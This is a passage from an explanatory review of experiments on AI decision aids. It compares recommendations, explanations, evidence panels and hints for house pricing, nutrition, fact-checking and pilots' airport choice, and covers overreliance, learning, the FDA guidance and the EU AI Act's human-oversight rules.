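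People with evidence on all three prices still chose the model's wrong price more than half the time. Some might have chosen it without help, but the experiment had no unaided group to show how many. The evidence itself could also mislead. For one house, it favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, so everybody chose "medium" when the right answer was "high".

These figures can go into the formula for choosing between displays, with evaluative AI in place of the status display. When the model was right, people did 6.6 points better with the recommendation, so *G* is 6.6 points. When the model was wrong, people chose its answer 20.6 points more often with the recommendation. *L* is at most 20.6 points, because someone who rejects the model's wrong price can still pick the other wrong one. If all errors are equally serious and *L* is 20.6 points, the recommendation is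 better when the model is right more than 76% of the time. If only half of the extra rejections led to the correct price, *L* is 10.3 points and the threshold is 61%.

The model in this experiment was right only 50% of the time, well below either threshold. Le and colleagues found that evaluative AI produced better decisions overall, scoring 0.27 against 0.29 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes (lower is better), but the model's low accuracy makes this result less impressive. If the model had been right 90% of the time, with the same *G* and *L*, recommendations would have led to four or five more correct decisions per hundred. In practice *L* would probably be larger, because people would check a better model's advice less.

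### Comments on the user's own thinking

Le and colleagues gave participants evidence on every price at once, so the experiment did not test what happens when people propose an answer and get comments on it. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) describes an assistant that comes closer to this. People chose between two options by uncovering facts about them one at a time, and decided when to stop. They could type notes along the way. On request, a language model summarised the notes, then asked them what they cared about most or still needed to know.

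In two experiments with 54 people each, participants chose more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant than without it, especially when useful facts appeared in no particular pattern. Nobody received a recommendation, so the experiments can't show whether one would have helped more.

This design is meant to help the user make better use of evidence she already has. It can't add facts she has missed, and if she writes down the wrong distance, an accurate summary will repeat it. A program that calculates the consequences of her plan from its own data could catch that mistake, but it could also introduce new ones.

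### What people learn from an explanation

A user who has to work out the answer may remember how to do it next time. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this with questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, and each fact came up in three questions. People answered the first of the three alone, the second with help and the third alone again.

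The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. Its explanation might be "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and its recommendation named the meal to choose. The assistant was always right, although the instructions described it as right most of the time.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement still possible. Someone who goes from 60% correct to 76% scores 0.4, because she has gained 16 of the 40 points available to her. The table shows average scores from three separate experiments. The figures in brackets are for questions that the same people answered without help, after which they were told only whether they were right.

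| What people saw | People | Improvement while they had help | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| The same, after a first decision | 268 | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but people learned a measurable amount only when they got the explanation alone. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think people who saw a recommendation didn't need to take in the explanation, while those who saw only the explanation had to understand it to use it.

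Leaving out the recommendation apparently did no harm here, since help improved results at least as much without it. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but the result differs sharply from the house-price one. The likely reason is that the explanation nearly gave the answer. If the question is which meal has more fat, and only one plate has avocado on it, "avocados are a significant source of fat" is almost a recommendation. An officer who reads "closest approach 150 metres" still has to work out much more before deciding what to do.

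The learning could offset some of the skill that people lose when an aid decides for them. But people answered the last questions in the same short session, so nobody knows how long the knowledge lasted. Those who said they enjoyed hard thinking also learned more from the explanation alone, scoring 0.39 compared with 0.26 for the rest.

The Meal Assistant never gave a false explanation. People can pick up an AI's mistakes, as Vicente and Matute's participants did, and someone who has to think hard about a false explanation might learn it as thoroughly as a true one.

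### Advice after a first decision

Gajos and Mamykina were surprised to find, in their second experiment, that asking people to decide before they saw the advice did not lead to learning. People used the advice to correct their answers, but may have accepted or rejected it without thinking about the explanation.

The main reason to delay advice is to reduce overreliance, and some evidence suggests that it does. Miller describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing" methods, one of which was to have people decide before they saw the advice. With these methods, people accepted slightly fewer wrong recommendations, but their overall performance did not improve significantly, and they liked these designs less than the others.

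Deciding before seeing the advice is far from complete protection against wrong advice. The physicians who used CORA always answered first, and some still gave up right answers when it contradicted them. Deciding first can also make experts too reluctant to use good advice. Le and colleagues summarise experiments in which radiologists who read an image before seeing the AI's answer made less use of its advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

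Deciding before seeing the advice has an advantage even when the advice changes no one's mind. If the officer chooses a right turn by herself and the aid then recommends one, the agreement is evidence that both are right. If she saw the advice first, her agreement may be very weak evidence. But deciding first means she has to make every decision herself, so the aid saves her no effort, and in an emergency the advice may arrive too late.

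### Evidence beside a verdict

Another approach keeps the recommendation but makes it easier to check by giving people easy access to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw claims that an AI system had judged true or false, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Beside each verdict, they saw how certain the system was and two boxes they could open to see the documents behind the verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third saw neither.

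For each of eight claims, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong.

| | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the verdicts, but people who got explanations read less. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence, though it didn't lead them to accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

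People opened the documents far more often than in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, in which only 10% to 28% clicked on links to an AI system's sources. Having the documents on the same screen probably helped, but people may also have opened them because the researchers had asked them to judge whether the system was reliable.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence allowed people to judge the system's output successfully. That may be true, but everyone in the experiment saw both the evidence and a verdict, so it can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have used without the evidence, or what would happen if the system withheld its verdict. People who turned down a verdict only had to ask for more research. They turned down 27% of the correct verdicts, which in a newsroom would mean a good deal of unnecessary work.

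In an early trial of the experiment, the researchers asked people whether the claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI system. The researchers had to change the question and add a time limit to get people to look at the system's verdict. This suggests that withholding a recommendation may make little difference when the evidence is short and people have plenty of time.

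### Support for pilots before an emergency

Pilots rarely have that much time, but they can do some of the thinking in advance. On a normal flight, they monitor nearby airports in case they have to land early. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a tablet program to support this habit and tested it in a flight simulator with 32 professional pilots from German airlines.

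Every version of the program had a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, distance and the fuel that would remain on landing. Eight pilots used each version:

- The plain version showed only the table, once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version also picked out up to three airports.
- The hints version marked possible problems in yellow or red, such as a strong crosswind, during normal flight as well as in the emergency. It never recommended an airport.
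- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

The hints are meant to address the same weakness as having the pilot decide before she sees the recommendation. A pilot who already has an airport in mind can compare the recommendation with her own plan, instead of starting from the recommendation and looking for faults in it.

In the scenario that tested overreliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The program favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no information about traffic, and many other flights would be heading there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the program considered only the information in the table.

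| | Plain table | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recommendations probably did mislead some pilots. A difference at least as large as that between the first two columns would arise by chance about 4% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The evidence that hints led to less overreliance than recommendations is much weaker. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which summarises this research, reports that they did, but the difference is only two pilots out of eight, and one at least that large would arise by chance about 60% of the time.

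The hints also steered some pilots towards Hanover. Berlin was a better choice, but its runway was slightly wet and the program marked this in red. Pilots who thought the wet runway was harmless still found the colour hard to ignore. Like the label "high risk", a red mark involves a judgment about how much a problem matters, so the program was still giving some advice even without a recommendation.

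The pilots' preparation helped little in this scenario because they had mostly planned for an emergency that required a quick landing, and this one left them time to find an airport convenient for the passengers. Preparation helped more when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Nearly everyone chose Casablanca, the nearest airport, with or without a recommendation, but pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with only recommendations (p = .07). Many pilots with the combined version had already settled on Casablanca for an urgent case, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Those with only recommendations had to check it from scratch.

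After an engine failure, all three AI versions saved 85 to 119 seconds compared with the plain table. Recommendations alone were no faster than hints alone in any of the scenarios, so designers can't assume that a recommendation is always the quickest help. Recommendations may be faster where users act on them without checking.

### What people want from advice

Of the 32 pilots, 17 found recommendations helpful or asked for them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All of them accepted the hints, although some objected to particular red marks. But 30 thought the most valuable feature was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided. One pilot compared delayed advice to good cockpit practice, in which the captain lets the first officer speak before giving his own opinion.

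People also value information when the advice comes from another person. *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes two studies in which Dalal and Bonaccio asked students to imagine making a decision, such as which job to apply for, and to rate different kinds of advice. The advice could recommend an option, warn against one, suggest a way to decide, give information about the options or offer sympathy. The students liked all of these but consistently preferred information.

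In the second study, participants imagined asking an expert instead of a friend. They still valued information most, but now they also particularly welcomed recommendations, especially about how to invest an inheritance. Most decision aids are more like an expert than a friend. Dalal and Bonaccio advise people to give information along with a recommendation, which is a reason to add evidence to a command display but not to remove the command.

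These ratings measured what students thought they would like, not whether the advice improved a decision. Miller reports a similar result from a talk in which he described one friend who always tells you what to do and another who only comments on your ideas. Only three of more than 100 people preferred the first. But Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the designs that made them think for themselves, so people may like the idea of working out their own answer more than they like doing it.

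Users who find a design tiresome may stop using it and lose its help entirely. In the hotline experiment, flags protected people from biased advice but also greatly reduced the unbiased model's influence. Presentation can reduce some of the effort. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot that answered questions about the same kind of factory data. The chatbot felt less demanding and was quicker for simple tasks, but these advantages shrank as tasks got more complex. Neither tool was consistently more accurate.

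### Rules on recommendations

The FDA's 2022 guidance on single recommendations gave software companies a reason to offer doctors several options, but the January 2026 version weakened that reason. Under the 2016 law behind the guidance, software is exempt from regulation as a device only if, among other conditions, health professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A list of treatments alone would not meet this condition, however long it was, but including evidence for and against each treatment would help. Miller's skin program would still be a device, because the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

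Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or override the output, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The article mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions, so it covers both status displays and command displays and doesn't favour either.

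Awareness alone may not help much. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all trained in evaluating AI output but still did worse when the chatbot's advice contained errors.
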